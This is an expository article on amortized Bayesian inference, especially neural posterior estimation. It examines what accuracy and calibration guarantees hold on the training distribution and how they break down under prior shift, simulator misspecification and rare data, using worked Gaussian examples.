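# Out-of-distribution guarantees for amortized inference models

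## Amortized inference and the distribution it is trained on

Amortized inference uses a neural network to do Bayesian statistics. Researchers train the network once, usually on simulated data, and it then returns an approximate answer for any new dataset in a single pass. The method is useful for analysing many datasets under one model, or one dataset very fast, as astronomers do when a gravitational wave arrives. But the network is trained on only one distribution of datasets, and the data a scientist later gives it may come from another. Researchers disagree about what guarantees are possible in that case.

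### From a simulator to a posterior

*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) introduces the setting with a thrown ball. The unknown parameter θ is the angle of the throw, and the data x are the distance the ball travels. A simulator is a program that takes an angle, adds a random tailwind and some measurement error, and returns a distance. The prior p(θ) describes which angles are plausible before any measurement, and in this example it is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. The likelihood p(x|θ) is the probability density of a distance given an angle. The simulator defines this density implicitly. Running the program at a given angle draws a distance from it, but for many scientific simulators nobody can write down or evaluate the likelihood function.

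Bayes' theorem combines the likelihood and the prior into the posterior, p(θ|x) ∝ p(x|θ)p(θ), which describes how plausible each angle is once the distance is known. For a ball that lands at 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw both reach 13 metres and a throw in between goes further.

The standard tool for computing a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It takes a long random walk through parameter values, accepting or rejecting each step according to prior times likelihood, so that in the long run the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. Variational inference, the main alternative, picks a tractable family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Both methods need the likelihood in some form and must start over for each new dataset, so the computation adds up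 when there are many datasets. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) describes a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide.

Amortized inference trains a network to map any dataset to an approximate posterior, and spreads the computation used in training over every later use of the network. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means writing it off over time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) includes a probability distribution over the problems to be solved in its general definition of an amortized method. Under this definition, the same network with a different distribution of problems is a different method, and it may not work equally well.

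### Neural posterior estimation

The most common version is neural posterior estimation (NPE), which goes back to *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (Papamakarios and Murray, 2016). For the thrown ball, it works as follows.

1. Draw an angle θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at that angle to get a distance x. Deistler and colleagues do this 1,000 times and so have 1,000 pairs (θ, x).
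3. Train an inference network q(θ|x), which takes a distance and returns a whole distribution over angles. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average of −log q(θ|x) over the simulated pairs, which means giving high density to the angle that really produced each distance.
4. Feed in a measured distance and read off the approximate posterior.

This procedure works without computing a posterior because the angles of the simulated throws that landed near 13 metres already follow the posterior for 13 metres, and the network scores best when its density matches their distribution. In the simplest case, the network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian. For posteriors with several peaks, practitioners use a normalizing flow, a network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one through a series of invertible steps. Deistler and colleagues report that posterior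 samples take milliseconds after training. Methods that learn the likelihood and then run MCMC can take seconds or minutes for each dataset.

An early experiment by Papamakarios and Murray shows how closely the network's accuracy follows its training data. The task was to infer the common centre of two overlapping Gaussians from a single data point with value 0. They trained one network on 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn from the full prior, and it learned good posteriors for a wide range of possible data points. For a second network, they concentrated the simulations on parameters that could plausibly have produced a 0. This took only 1,800 simulations in total, but the posteriors were accurate only near 0.

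### Three relatives

The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, amortizes inference for a model that is itself being learned. A decoder network turns hidden variables into data, such as images, and an encoder network maps each image to an approximate posterior over the hidden variables that might have produced it. The two networks train together on real examples, so the training distribution is whatever collection of images the modeller had. Amos reports that one such encoder took 0.4 milliseconds to process a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits, while solving the same problems from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

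A prior-data fitted network (PFN) predicts labels directly, without first inferring parameters. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, draw a random task from a prior over tasks, generate a small dataset of inputs and labels from it, hide some of the labels, and train a transformer to predict them from the rest of the dataset. They repeat this over many synthetic datasets. Given a real dataset and a new input, the trained network approximates the Bayesian predictive distribution, which averages over all the tasks that remain plausible given the data. The method requires only the ability to sample datasets. On one family of problems, the network was more than 200 times faster than the usual approximation and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than a leading MCMC method, and it was closer to the exact answer than either. However, the test datasets came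 from the same prior as the training datasets. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) lists later uses of PFNs, including prediction on tabular data, Bayesian optimization and causal inference.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) need no simulated pairs, only a function R that can be evaluated and is proportional to the target probability. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) calls R a reward. The network builds an object, such as a graph, in a sequence of random steps, and training adjusts the steps until the probability of ending at each object is proportional to its reward. If the reward is prior times likelihood, the trained network samples from the posterior. When only one sequence of steps leads to each object, *One Proposal for Every Margin* (2026) gives a common training loss as (log Z + log P − log R)², where P is the probability that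 the network builds the object and Z is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every object exactly when P = R/Z. A GFlowNet also has a training distribution, which consists of the objects it built while learning. Bengio and colleagues concede that the approach would be as hopeless as MCMC can be if the high-reward objects shared no structure that let the network generalize to objects it had never built.

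### A case where the exact answer is known

The exact posterior is usually out of reach for real simulators, so a problem in which everything has a formula is a useful example. Let the parameter come from a standard Gaussian, θ ~ N(0, 1), and let the simulator add standard Gaussian noise, x|θ ~ N(θ, 1), where the second number in each bracket is a variance. The simulated data then follow the training distribution, x ~ N(0, 2), also called the prior predictive distribution. The exact posterior is N(x/2, 1/2). Because the prior and the measurement are equally precise, the posterior mean lies halfway between the prior mean and the measured value, and the posterior variance is half that of either. A perfect inference network would return this posterior for every x. About 95% of its training data would lie between −2.8 and 2.8.

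To say how far a network is from perfect, the literature mostly uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(θ) log [p(θ)/q(θ)] dθ.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Take x = 2, for which the exact posterior is N(1, 1/2), and suppose the network returns N(1.5, 1/2), which has the right variance but a mean 0.5 too high. The divergence is 0.5² = 0.25 nats. In this example, whenever the variance is right and the mean is off by d, the divergence is d². The order of p and q matters in general. NPE training reduces KL(p‖q), where p is the exact posterior, on average over the simulated data, while training the encoder of a variational autoencoder reduces the reverse, KL(q‖p).

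### Four ways to leave the training data behind

Suppose the simulator is right, but the parameters follow N(3, 1) in deployment instead of the N(0, 1) used in training. This is called prior shift. The new data follow N(3, 2), so half of them exceed 3, a value that only 1.7% of the training data exceeded. One risk is that the network may be inaccurate in this region because it had few examples there. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026) call this error extrapolation bias in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*. They use a related, many-dimensional Gaussian model, with the data moved to means of 5 and 8.

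The other problem remains even if the network is perfect. It would return N(x/2, 1/2), the exact posterior under the training prior and simulator (the nominal posterior). The correct posterior under the new prior is N((x + 3)/2, 1/2), whose mean is 1.5 higher for every x, a divergence of 2.25 nats. Coverage, the rate at which an interval contains the true parameter, would fall to about 32% for the nominal 90% intervals. This problem has a known correction. Papamakarios and Murray prove that a network trained with parameters from the wrong prior learns the right posterior multiplied by the ratio of the wrong prior to the right one. Anyone who knows both priors can therefore divide out the ratio, but in practice the new prior is often unknown.

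Misspecification, or a simulation gap, means that the simulator itself is wrong. Suppose the real noise has variance 9 but the simulator uses 1. At x = 4 the nominal posterior is N(2, 1/2), while the correct one is N(0.4, 0.9), which is wider and much closer to zero. Over many datasets, the nominal 90% intervals would contain the true parameter 54% of the time. The gap is more obvious in the ball-throwing example of Deistler and colleagues, where a strong gust carries the ball further than any simulated throw, so no angle explains the measurement. They also count a prior that excludes the true parameter as misspecification. Reserving the word for a wrong simulator is more convenient, because a wrong simulator has no repair as simple as the one just described for a wrong prior.

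The number of observations can also change. With n measurements of the same θ, the exact posterior has variance 1/(n + 1), so a network has to learn how fast its posterior should narrow as n grows. NPE must generally train on datasets of the size it will meet later, which Deistler and colleagues count as a disadvantage compared with methods that learn the likelihood of a single observation and multiply these likelihoods together. If a network has trained on up to 10 measurements and then receives 100, the correct variance is 1/101, which is smaller than any in its training examples. *Universal priors* (2026), a study of transformers pretrained on synthetic statistical problems, treats this as a problem of length generalization. Its theorems assume that on longer inputs the transformer's output behaves like a Bayesian posterior with the likelihood raised to some power α. In the Gaussian example,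 the variance would then be 1/(1 + αn). With α = 0.1, say, 100 measurements would give a variance of 1/11, which is the correct value for 10 measurements.

Finally, the data may be unusual even when the prior, simulator and dataset size are all right. A measurement of x = 6 or more turns up about once in 90,000 simulations. The exact posterior at x = 6 has mean 3 and variance 1/2, the same variance as for any other measurement. But a network trained on 10,000 pairs has most likely had no example near x = 6, and a mistake there barely changes the average training loss. Such a dataset is still in-distribution, because it comes from the training distribution. Conversely, a measurement of 1 generated under the shifted prior is out-of-distribution (OOD), although training contained thousands like it. Both terms describe where data come from, which cannot always be determined from a single dataset.

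### What can be promised

*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, offers estimates for any new data "compatible with the joint model", meaning the prior and simulator together. As the Gaussian example shows, other data raise two questions: whether the network's output stays close to the nominal posterior, and whether the nominal posterior is any guide to the true parameter. There are six views on what, if anything, holds for such data, and they do not all address the same question.

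- Nothing is promised beyond the simulated data, and a network's output there need not correspond to the posterior of any model.
- Guarantees carry over, at a computable price, when one can bound how far the new distribution departs from the old.
- Wider training is the answer, since a broad enough range of priors and simulators would bring the troublesome data inside the training distribution.
- Where synthetic training examples, or evaluations of a target density, are available without limit, generalization becomes a matter of compute.
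- Each new dataset must be checked on its own, with a slower method in reserve for those that fail.
- The training or the target should allow for a wrong model from the start, because an exact posterior under a wrong simulator was never worth having.

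## What training guarantees on data like the training data

A short proof guarantees an inference network's performance on data from its training distribution, provided the network has reached the lowest possible training loss. Trained networks don't reach this minimum, and because the loss is an average over all the datasets the simulator might produce, a network with a small average error can still have a large error on some of them.

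### The training loss as an average error

NPE minimizes the average of −log q(θ|x) over simulated pairs. With unlimited simulations, this average becomes the expectation

L(q) = E[−log q(θ|x)],

where θ comes from the prior and x from the simulator run at θ. Adding and subtracting log p(θ|x), the log density of the nominal posterior, splits it into two terms:

L(q) = E[−log p(θ|x)] + E[log p(θ|x) − log q(θ|x)].

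The term E[−log p(θ|x)] is the average entropy of the nominal posterior, or how uncertain the parameter remains once the data are known. It depends on the prior and the simulator but not on the network, so training cannot change it. To read the other term, hold x fixed. The parameters that could have produced x then follow the nominal posterior, and averaging log p − log q over them gives the KL divergence from the previous section. Therefore

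L(q) = constant + E[KL(p(θ|x)‖q(θ|x))],

where the remaining average runs over datasets x from the training distribution. Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions agree, the loss reaches its minimum when the network returns the nominal posterior. Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, prove a version for networks that first compress the data into a few summary statistics. The best such network returns the posterior given the summaries, and the best summaries are those that lose the least information about θ.

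In the Gaussian example the constant is ½ log(πe), or about 1.072 nats. A network with an expected loss of 1.082 is therefore 0.01 nats from the exact posterior on average. With a real simulator nobody knows the constant, so a researcher can use the loss to tell which of two networks is better, but not how far either is from the exact posterior.

The result holds "almost everywhere" under the training distribution, so the network may still be wrong on a set of datasets with probability zero. If the simulator can never produce a certain kind of dataset, the network's output there doesn't affect the loss and could be anything. In the Gaussian example, every value of x has positive density, so a continuous network at the exact minimum would be right even at x = 100, far into the tail. If the average error is small but not zero, the guarantee is much weaker.

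### What a small average allows

Markov's inequality bounds how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its mean. Applied to the network's error, it gives

P(KL > t) ≤ E[KL]/t.

If the mean error is 0.01 nats, the error can be 0.1 nats or more on up to 10% of datasets from the training distribution, and 1 nat or more on up to 1%. These bounds can't be tightened without further assumptions, because a network could have no error on 90% of datasets and an error of 0.1 nats on the rest.

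Suppose the network in the Gaussian example gets the variance right. With an error of 0.1 nats, its posterior mean is off by 0.32, and its 90% intervals have about 87% probability under the exact posterior, which most users could accept. With an error of 1 nat, the mean is off by 1 and that probability drops to 59%.

Even for data from the training distribution, the average error cannot be used to identify which datasets are affected. The largest errors may be on rare datasets, such as the one measurement in 90,000 that reaches 6 or more in the Gaussian example. The network's error could average 900 nats on such measurements, enough to put the posterior mean 30 units from where it should be, and add only 0.01 to the loss. A real network would probably do better, since neural networks tend to vary smoothly from one input to the next, but the loss does not guarantee it.

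### From the ideal network to a trained one

A trained network misses the minimum for several reasons. Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, separate them for a simpler kind of network, which returns only a point estimate of θ and learns by minimizing squared error. They write its expected squared error as a sum of

- the Bayes risk, which is the error that even the exact posterior mean would make;
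- the approximation error, because no network of the chosen size and type may match the posterior mean exactly;
- the generalization error, because the network learned from a finite number of simulations;
- an algorithm term, because training does not find the exact minimum of the loss on those simulations.

In the Gaussian example the Bayes risk is 0.5, the variance of the exact posterior. Rödder and colleagues give conditions under which the approximation and generalization errors vanish as the number of simulations and the size of each dataset grow, and they check these conditions for some common models of spatial data and extreme events. They leave the algorithm term to other literature. This term is usually negative. For instance, stopping training early tends to give a network that fits the simulations a little worse but new data better.

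For full posteriors, imperfect optimization can do more harm. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can get stuck. Many inference networks have two parts, a summary network that compresses the dataset into a short list of numbers and a second network that turns those numbers into a posterior. Suppose the model has two parameters and, early in training, the summaries carry information about only one of them. The best the second network can do is return the right posterior for that parameter and the prior for the other, ignoring the uninformative summaries. But the summary network learns only from gradients that pass through the second network. If the second network ignores a summary, almost no gradient flows back to improve it, so the summary stays uninformative and the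 second network keeps ignoring it. Training can leave this state in principle, but only slowly, because the weak signal is easily lost in the noise of ordinary training. Training may therefore look finished while the network still returns the prior for one parameter.

Olischläger and colleagues detect the problem by checking whether some linear combination of the summaries can recover each direction in parameter space. To address it, they add a loss term that trains some of the summaries to predict the posterior mean. This closed the existing gaps in all but one of their case studies.

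### Two gaps from the autoencoder literature

Researchers working on variational autoencoders met these problems earlier, and in 2018 Cremer and colleagues named one of them the amortization gap. An encoder uses the same weights for every image, so its posterior for a particular image can be worse than the best one in the same family of distributions. If the encoder can only output Gaussians, the gap is the difference between the Gaussian it returns and the one that a separate optimization for that image would find. A more flexible family does not by itself remove the gap, because the encoder still has to find the right member for each image.

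Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, defined the generalization gap as the average shortfall that remains on new images when the encoder is powerful enough to have no amortization gap on its training images. To measure it, they trained an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits for 1,000 passes through the data. Its performance kept improving on the training images but got worse on the test images. They then froze the decoder and retrained the encoder on the test images, which nobody could do in normal use but which shows what the best available posteriors would achieve. With these posteriors, test performance hardly declined during training. Most of the overfitting was therefore in the encoder, and the decoder had overfitted only slightly.

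Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to let the decoder generate extra training images for the encoder. In one experiment, a previously trained decoder served as the true source of the data, so the model was perfect by construction. Encoders that could train on fresh samples from it did better on test images than one limited to a fixed set of 10,000. When the decoder models the real images imperfectly, the extra images can do harm, but they found that an even mix of generated and real images worked well.

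NPE has always been trained on generated data. A researcher with a fast simulator can draw new pairs at every training step, so no pair repeats and the network cannot memorize a fixed training set. Researchers with slow simulators have to train on a finite set of simulations, so the generalization gap remains. The amortization gap remains in both cases.

Li and Tang measured how much a network's posteriors improve when they are refined separately for each dataset. They trained several networks on a benchmark problem with five parameters and a four-peaked posterior. For each observed dataset they then ran a local refinement, a form of MCMC that starts from the network's samples and moves them towards parameters whose simulated summaries match the observed ones. They compared the posteriors with the exact one by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that researchers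 can estimate from samples. The networks were already fairly good, but refinement still reduced the squared distance by 10 to 35%, depending on the training loss and the number of observations. For a standard network trained on the log loss, with 100 observations per dataset, it fell from 0.0253 to 0.0199.

### How many simulations are enough

Li and Tang also prove a bound for a finite number of simulations N. With probability at least 1 − 1/N over the random training set, the expected squared MMD between the nominal posterior and the network's output is at most a constant times

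ε + T log(N)/(N hᵈ),

leaving out some factors inside the logarithm. Here ε is the smallest error that any network of the chosen type could achieve, T measures how complicated these networks are, d is the number of parameters, and h is the scale at which the MMD compares the two distributions. A larger network reduces ε but raises T, and then needs more simulations.

The bound shows when the required number of simulations, N, stays manageable. A dataset of n measurements is an input with at least n dimensions, and classical theory for unstructured inputs would make N grow exponentially in n. If the data have good low-dimensional summaries, N needs to grow only as a power of n. For large datasets with one parameter and one number per measurement, that power is 3.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. At n = 100, this gives 10 million times an unknown constant. The bound is an upper limit on the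 number needed, and networks often do well with far fewer simulations. But the theorem's expectation is over the training distribution, and Li and Tang point out that a gap may remain for any given dataset.

A different kind of theorem asks whether the network finds the true parameter as data accumulate. Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, treat NPE on summary statistics of n observations. Their concentration theorem says, roughly, that the network's posterior gathers around the true parameter at the usual statistical rate, so that its width shrinks like 1/√n, provided that

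- the summaries settle down to a limit at that rate as n grows, and the limit identifies the parameter;
- the prior gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of the true value;
- the simulator is compatible with the data, meaning that some parameter value lets it reproduce the observed summaries;
- the network's KL error falls fast enough as n grows.

A corollary turns the last condition into a number of simulations. For d parameters, s summaries and a posterior density with smoothness β (roughly, how many derivatives it has), N must grow at least as fast as

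n^(1 + (d + s)/(2β)) · log n,

up to a constant. The example by Frazier and colleagues has 5 parameters, 10 summaries, 1,000 observations and smoothness 10. The exponent is then 1.75, and they arrive at about 178,000 simulations. That number is 1,000^1.75 alone. Including the factor log n would raise it to about 1.2 million, and since the constant is unknown, neither number is a recipe for a particular problem.

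The formula is more useful for showing what makes a problem hard. If the smoothness is 5 instead of 10, the power of n rises from 178,000 to about 32 million, and at smoothness 2 it is about 180 trillion. Doubling the number of summaries to 20 at the original smoothness gives 5.6 million. Adding summaries to try to preserve information therefore raises the number of simulations this guarantee requires, and for a posterior with sharp features it may require more than anyone could realistically run. The older alternative, approximate Bayesian computation, keeps the simulated parameters whose data fall close to the observed data. Frazier and colleagues prove that NPE can match its accuracy, often with much less computation.

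Two later theorems rely even more visibly on assumptions about the network. In *Compressed Simulation-Based Inference*, Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) replace learned summaries with averages of random cosine functions of the data. They show that, for a model with p parameters, 2p + 1 such averages are enough for the network's posterior to concentrate on the true value. They assume that, as the number of simulations grows, the network converges to the exact posterior given these summaries, on average over datasets that the simulator produces at the true parameter. This is a stronger assumption than convergence on average over the whole prior. The theorem guarantees that some number of simulations suffices for each n, but it does not give that number.

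*AIM* (2026), which concerns models of movement between a set of states, assumes that the KL error goes to zero at the observed summaries. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions whose KL divergence is K differ in the probability they assign to any event by at most √(K/2). So if K goes to zero and the exact posterior concentrates on the truth, the network's posterior must concentrate there too. But training does not establish the assumption, because a small average loss does not guarantee a small K at a particular dataset.

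### Checking calibration

Practitioners cannot use theorems with unknown constants to certify a particular network, so they test the network on fresh simulations. The most common test is simulation-based calibration.

1. Draw a parameter θ from the prior and simulate a dataset x from it.
2. Give x to the network and draw, say, 99 samples from its posterior.
3. Count how many of the samples are smaller than the true θ. The result is a rank between 0 and 99.
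4. Repeat this many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the network returns the exact posterior, the true θ and the 99 samples are all draws from the same distribution, so each rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A posterior that is too narrow often leaves the true value outside the range of the samples, so ranks pile up at both ends. One that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and a biased one tilts the histogram to one side.

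Expected coverage is a closely related test. For each simulated dataset, the test finds the smallest region to which the network assigns 90% probability and checks whether it contains the true parameter. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) defines expected coverage as the probability that it does, over the joint distribution of parameters and data. This probability should be 90%. If it is lower, the network is overconfident.

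Both tests can miss serious errors, because they average over the same distribution as the training loss. A network whose 90% regions contain the true parameter 99% of the time for half the datasets and 81% of the time for the other half has an expected coverage of exactly 90%. In the most extreme case, a network ignores the data and always returns the prior. Its ranks are uniform because the true parameters also come from the prior. In the Gaussian example, such a network is 0.35 nats from the exact posterior on average and still passes both tests. As Olischläger and colleagues point out, a network stuck in training does this for the parameters it has not learned. Checking how much the posterior narrows relative to the prior would expose the failure, so the calibration tests should not be used alone.

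Even so, many networks fail calibration checks. In 2022 Hermans and colleagues compared the expected coverage of the main simulation-based methods on test data from the training distribution and found that all of them could produce overconfident posteriors. Patel and colleagues describe miscalibration in these results as seemingly omnipresent, whether a network learns the posterior, the likelihood or a ratio of densities. The theory is most favourable for data from the training distribution, so researchers cannot assume that a network is accurate even when there is no shift.

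Hermans and colleagues suggested averaging the posteriors of several networks. This improved calibration in their experiments, but it requires training every network and provides no guarantee. In the same year, Delaunoy and colleagues added a penalty to the training of ratio networks that pushes them towards wider posteriors. In 2023 they extended it to posterior networks, and Falkiewicz and colleagues penalized the coverage error directly. Favoring wider posteriors is sensible because scientists often prefer a posterior that is too wide to one that is too narrow. Patel and colleagues object that the weight of the penalty needs tuning, that the best weight is unknown without the true posterior, and that the results can be too conservative. Olischläger and colleagues add that such a penalty cannot distinguish a good posterior from the prior. In *CoLT*, Chen, Bansal and Scott (2025) propose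 a stricter test that looks for differences between the network's posterior and the true one, whereas a calibration test checks only coverage.

### A coverage guarantee for any network

Patel and colleagues instead correct the coverage after training, using a method called CANVI. It uses conformal prediction, a general technique for turning any predictor's output into regions with guaranteed coverage. The simplest case has one trained network q.

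1. Simulate a fresh set of pairs (θ, x), say 999 of them.
2. Give each pair the score 1/q(θ|x), which is large when the network considered the true parameter implausible.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as a threshold.
4. For a new dataset, return the region of all parameters whose score is below or equal to the threshold.

If the new dataset and its true parameter come from the same distribution as the 999 pairs, the new score is equally likely to take any position among the old ones. It therefore falls at or below the 900th with probability at least 90%, and at most 90.1% if the scores have a continuous distribution. This guarantee holds for a finite number of simulations and however bad the network is, but a bad network produces larger regions. If the network is exact and the density cutoff for 90% is the same for all datasets, as in the Gaussian example, the regions have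 the right coverage for every dataset and not only on average, apart from the small error in the threshold.

The full CANVI method starts with several networks and picks the one with the smallest regions. Choosing a network by its performance on the calibration pairs would invalidate the argument, since those pairs would no longer be exchangeable with new data. CANVI therefore computes the final threshold on another fresh set of pairs.

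The guarantee again holds only on average across datasets. Suppose that in the Gaussian example a network is exact when x lies between −3 and 3 but gives the true parameter almost no density when x is outside that range, as it is in about 3.4% of simulated datasets. With the threshold set for 90% coverage overall, the regions contain the true parameter 93.2% of the time inside the range and practically never outside it. Patel and colleagues note that the method can be extended to guarantee coverage separately within groups of datasets, which would help here if the outer datasets were made a group. The argument no longer holds for data from a different distribution, because the new score is not equally likely to take any position. Restoring the guarantee then requires some knowledge of the shift.

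## The view that nothing is promised beyond the simulated data

The most cautious view is that, without knowledge of the shift, training gives no guarantee about data unlike the simulations. Its main proponents are statisticians, among them David Frazier, Ryan Kelly, David Warne and Christopher Drovandi, who study neural posterior estimation (NPE) with tools developed for approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). They allow that a network may do well on such data but hold that its training gives no reason to expect this.

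### Two networks with the same loss

Suppose two inference networks return the same posterior for every training dataset but different posteriors for other datasets. Both have the same training loss, because the loss is an average over the training set, so a researcher cannot use it to choose between them. Testing them on fresh simulations helps only if some of those simulations produce datasets on which the networks differ, and the simulator may produce such datasets once in a trillion runs or never.

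The difference can be large in the Gaussian example. A network could return the exact posterior, N(x/2, 1/2), for measurements x between −4 and 4, but N(2, 1/2) for every larger measurement and N(−2, 1/2) for every smaller one.

| Measurement x | Exact posterior mean | Clipped network's mean | Error in nats | Simulations beyond ±x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 100,000 |
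| 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 in 100 million |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 1.5 in a trillion |

The clipped network's average error over the training distribution is only about 0.0004 nats, because few simulations fall beyond ±4 and most of those are just outside, where the posterior mean is off by about 0.2. Estimating the loss from 10,000 fresh simulations would give a standard error of about 0.007 nats, some 18 times the network's average error. Calibration tests would not reveal the problem either, because the network's 90% intervals contain the true parameter in 89.99% of simulations. Yet at x = 10, its 90% interval contains only 0.5% of the exact posterior probability.

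Large measurements can be much more common in deployment than in training. Under the shifted prior from the first section, N(3, 1), measurements above 6 make up 1.7% of the data, about 1,500 times their share in training.

### The compatibility condition

Frazier and colleagues explain extrapolation bias by comparing NPE with ABC. NPE learns from the whole training distribution, whereas ABC uses only the simulations close to the observed data. If the simulator rarely produces summaries near the observed ones, they argue, NPE will be less accurate than ABC. ABC also becomes slow in this situation, but the researcher notices because it accepts almost no simulations, whereas an NPE network returns its answer as quickly as usual, so its speed gives no such warning.

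Their concentration theorem, under which the network's posterior gathers around the true parameter as data accumulate, therefore needs a condition that connects the simulator to the real data. This compatibility condition (Assumption 3 in their paper) has two parts, stated in terms of b₀, the value at which the observed summaries settle as the number of observations n grows, and b(θ), the average summaries that the simulator produces at θ.

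- Some parameter value θ₀ makes b(θ₀) equal to b₀, at least in the limit of large n.
- For parameters close to θ₀, the simulator's density at the summaries is at least a fixed fraction of their real density, except on a set of summaries that real data rarely produce.

Compatibility doesn't require a correct simulator, and it depends on the choice of summaries. Suppose that in the Gaussian example the real noise has variance 9, the simulator uses 1, and each dataset contains many measurements of the same θ. If the only summary is the sample mean, the simulator is compatible because it can reproduce that mean at the true θ. The posterior then concentrates around the true value but is too narrow, and in large samples its nominal 90% intervals contain the true parameter only about 42% of the time. If the researcher adds the sample variance as a second summary, the simulator is no longer compatible,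 because the sample variance approaches 9 in the real data but 1 in the simulations, whatever the value of θ.

Compatibility enters the proof of the theorem through an assumption about the network's accuracy. For large n the observed summaries are close to b₀, and Frazier and colleagues assume that neither the exact posterior nor the network's output changes much between the two points. They also assume that the network's KL error at b₀ goes to zero as the number of simulations N grows. But if no parameter value produces summaries near b₀, the network has no training examples there, however many simulations are run, and Frazier and colleagues write that "there is no hope" of satisfying this second assumption.

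The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so a network might still happen to be accurate when they fail. In their discussion, Frazier and colleagues say only that guarantees do not appear feasible without compatibility, even as n and N increase, and they leave a rigorous theory of the incompatible case to future work.

In *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026) measure incompatibility as the smallest distance between b₀ and b(θ) over all parameter values. In the example with two summaries, this distance is 8, the gap between a variance of 9 and a variance of 1. They point out that ABC still has a well-defined target when the distance is positive. It concentrates on the pseudo-true parameter, the value that brings the simulated summaries closest to the observed ones. A network instead has to extrapolate, and its posterior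 is often overconfident or misleading.

A compatible simulator can also leave the network short of useful examples. Kelly and colleagues cite a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, a type of neuron, in which 99.98% of the simulations drawn from the prior had undefined features that researchers had to fill in. Both papers recommend preconditioning, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses a preliminary run that takes little compute to find parameters whose simulations resemble the observed data, then trains the network mostly on simulations from those parameters. This gives the network more relevant examples, but it ties the network to one dataset, so much of the benefit of amortization is lost. Preconditioning also cannot find a close match if the simulator cannot produce one.

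### An experiment with a moving average

Frazier and colleagues tested whether more simulations help when the data are incompatible. They used a simple time-series model in which each observation is a new random shock plus the two previous shocks, weighted by unknown parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The shocks have variance 1. They summarized each series for the network by its sample variance and its autocovariances at lags one and two, which measure how strongly observations one or two steps apart move together.

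In this model the average sample variance is 1 + θ₁² + θ₂², which cannot be less than 1, so a long series with a sample variance well below 1 is incompatible with the simulator. Frazier and colleagues fixed the observed variance at 0.99 in one case and 0.01 in the other. In each case they trained networks on n, n log n, n^1.5 and n² simulations and estimated the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's output.

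The divergence fell with more simulations at 0.99, but at 0.01 more simulations didn't make the network more accurate. Since the usual response to an inaccurate network is to simulate more, this supports the practical part of the statisticians' case.

The two cases are far apart, however. With 1,000 observations, for example, and both parameters at zero, the sample variance has a standard deviation of about 0.045. A value of 0.99 is then ordinary, while 0.01 lies 22 standard deviations below the mean. The experiment shows that extra simulations stop helping somewhere between these values, but not where. The reference posterior is also approximate, because Frazier and colleagues computed it by treating the summaries as Gaussian. This approximation is good for long series near the centre of the distribution but doubtful so far into the tail, so part of the divergence at 0.01 could come from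 the reference.

### What MCMC still computes

A wrong simulator affects every Bayesian method, but it can cause an additional error in amortized inference, which Kühmichel and colleagues explain by comparison with MCMC. A converged MCMC sampler returns the posterior for the assumed prior and likelihood, even if that posterior describes reality badly. A network given data unlike its simulations may return a different result, which depends on its training data and architecture and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update for the model.

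MCMC evaluates the likelihood at the observed data. In the Gaussian example, a sampler given x = 10 multiplies the prior by the density of that measurement at each θ and arrives at N(5, 1/2), even though a simulator would almost never produce such a measurement. The clipped network returns N(2, 1/2), and it would return the same for x = 20 or x = 1,000, although under the assumed model a larger measurement always moves the posterior.

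Anyone who accepts the prior and the likelihood should accept the MCMC posterior for θ, so a colleague who disagrees with the conclusion can look for the faulty assumption. If a network's output differs from the posterior that the prior and likelihood imply, changing those assumptions may not explain or correct the output.

The contrast with MCMC has limits. MCMC may fail to converge in the time available, and for many simulators it can only run on a learned likelihood, which is subject to the same objection. Kelly and colleagues say that learned likelihoods, like NPE, have to extrapolate when the data are incompatible. Even when MCMC computes the posterior accurately, that posterior may be far from the truth.

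### Network error and model error

Two errors can separate the network's output from the answer the scientist wants. The network error is the distance from the output to the nominal posterior, and the model error is the distance from the nominal posterior to the answer the scientist wants. Converged MCMC with an exact likelihood has no network error, but it has the full model error. More or better training can reduce the network error, but changing the model error requires changing the prior, the simulator or the target of the inference.

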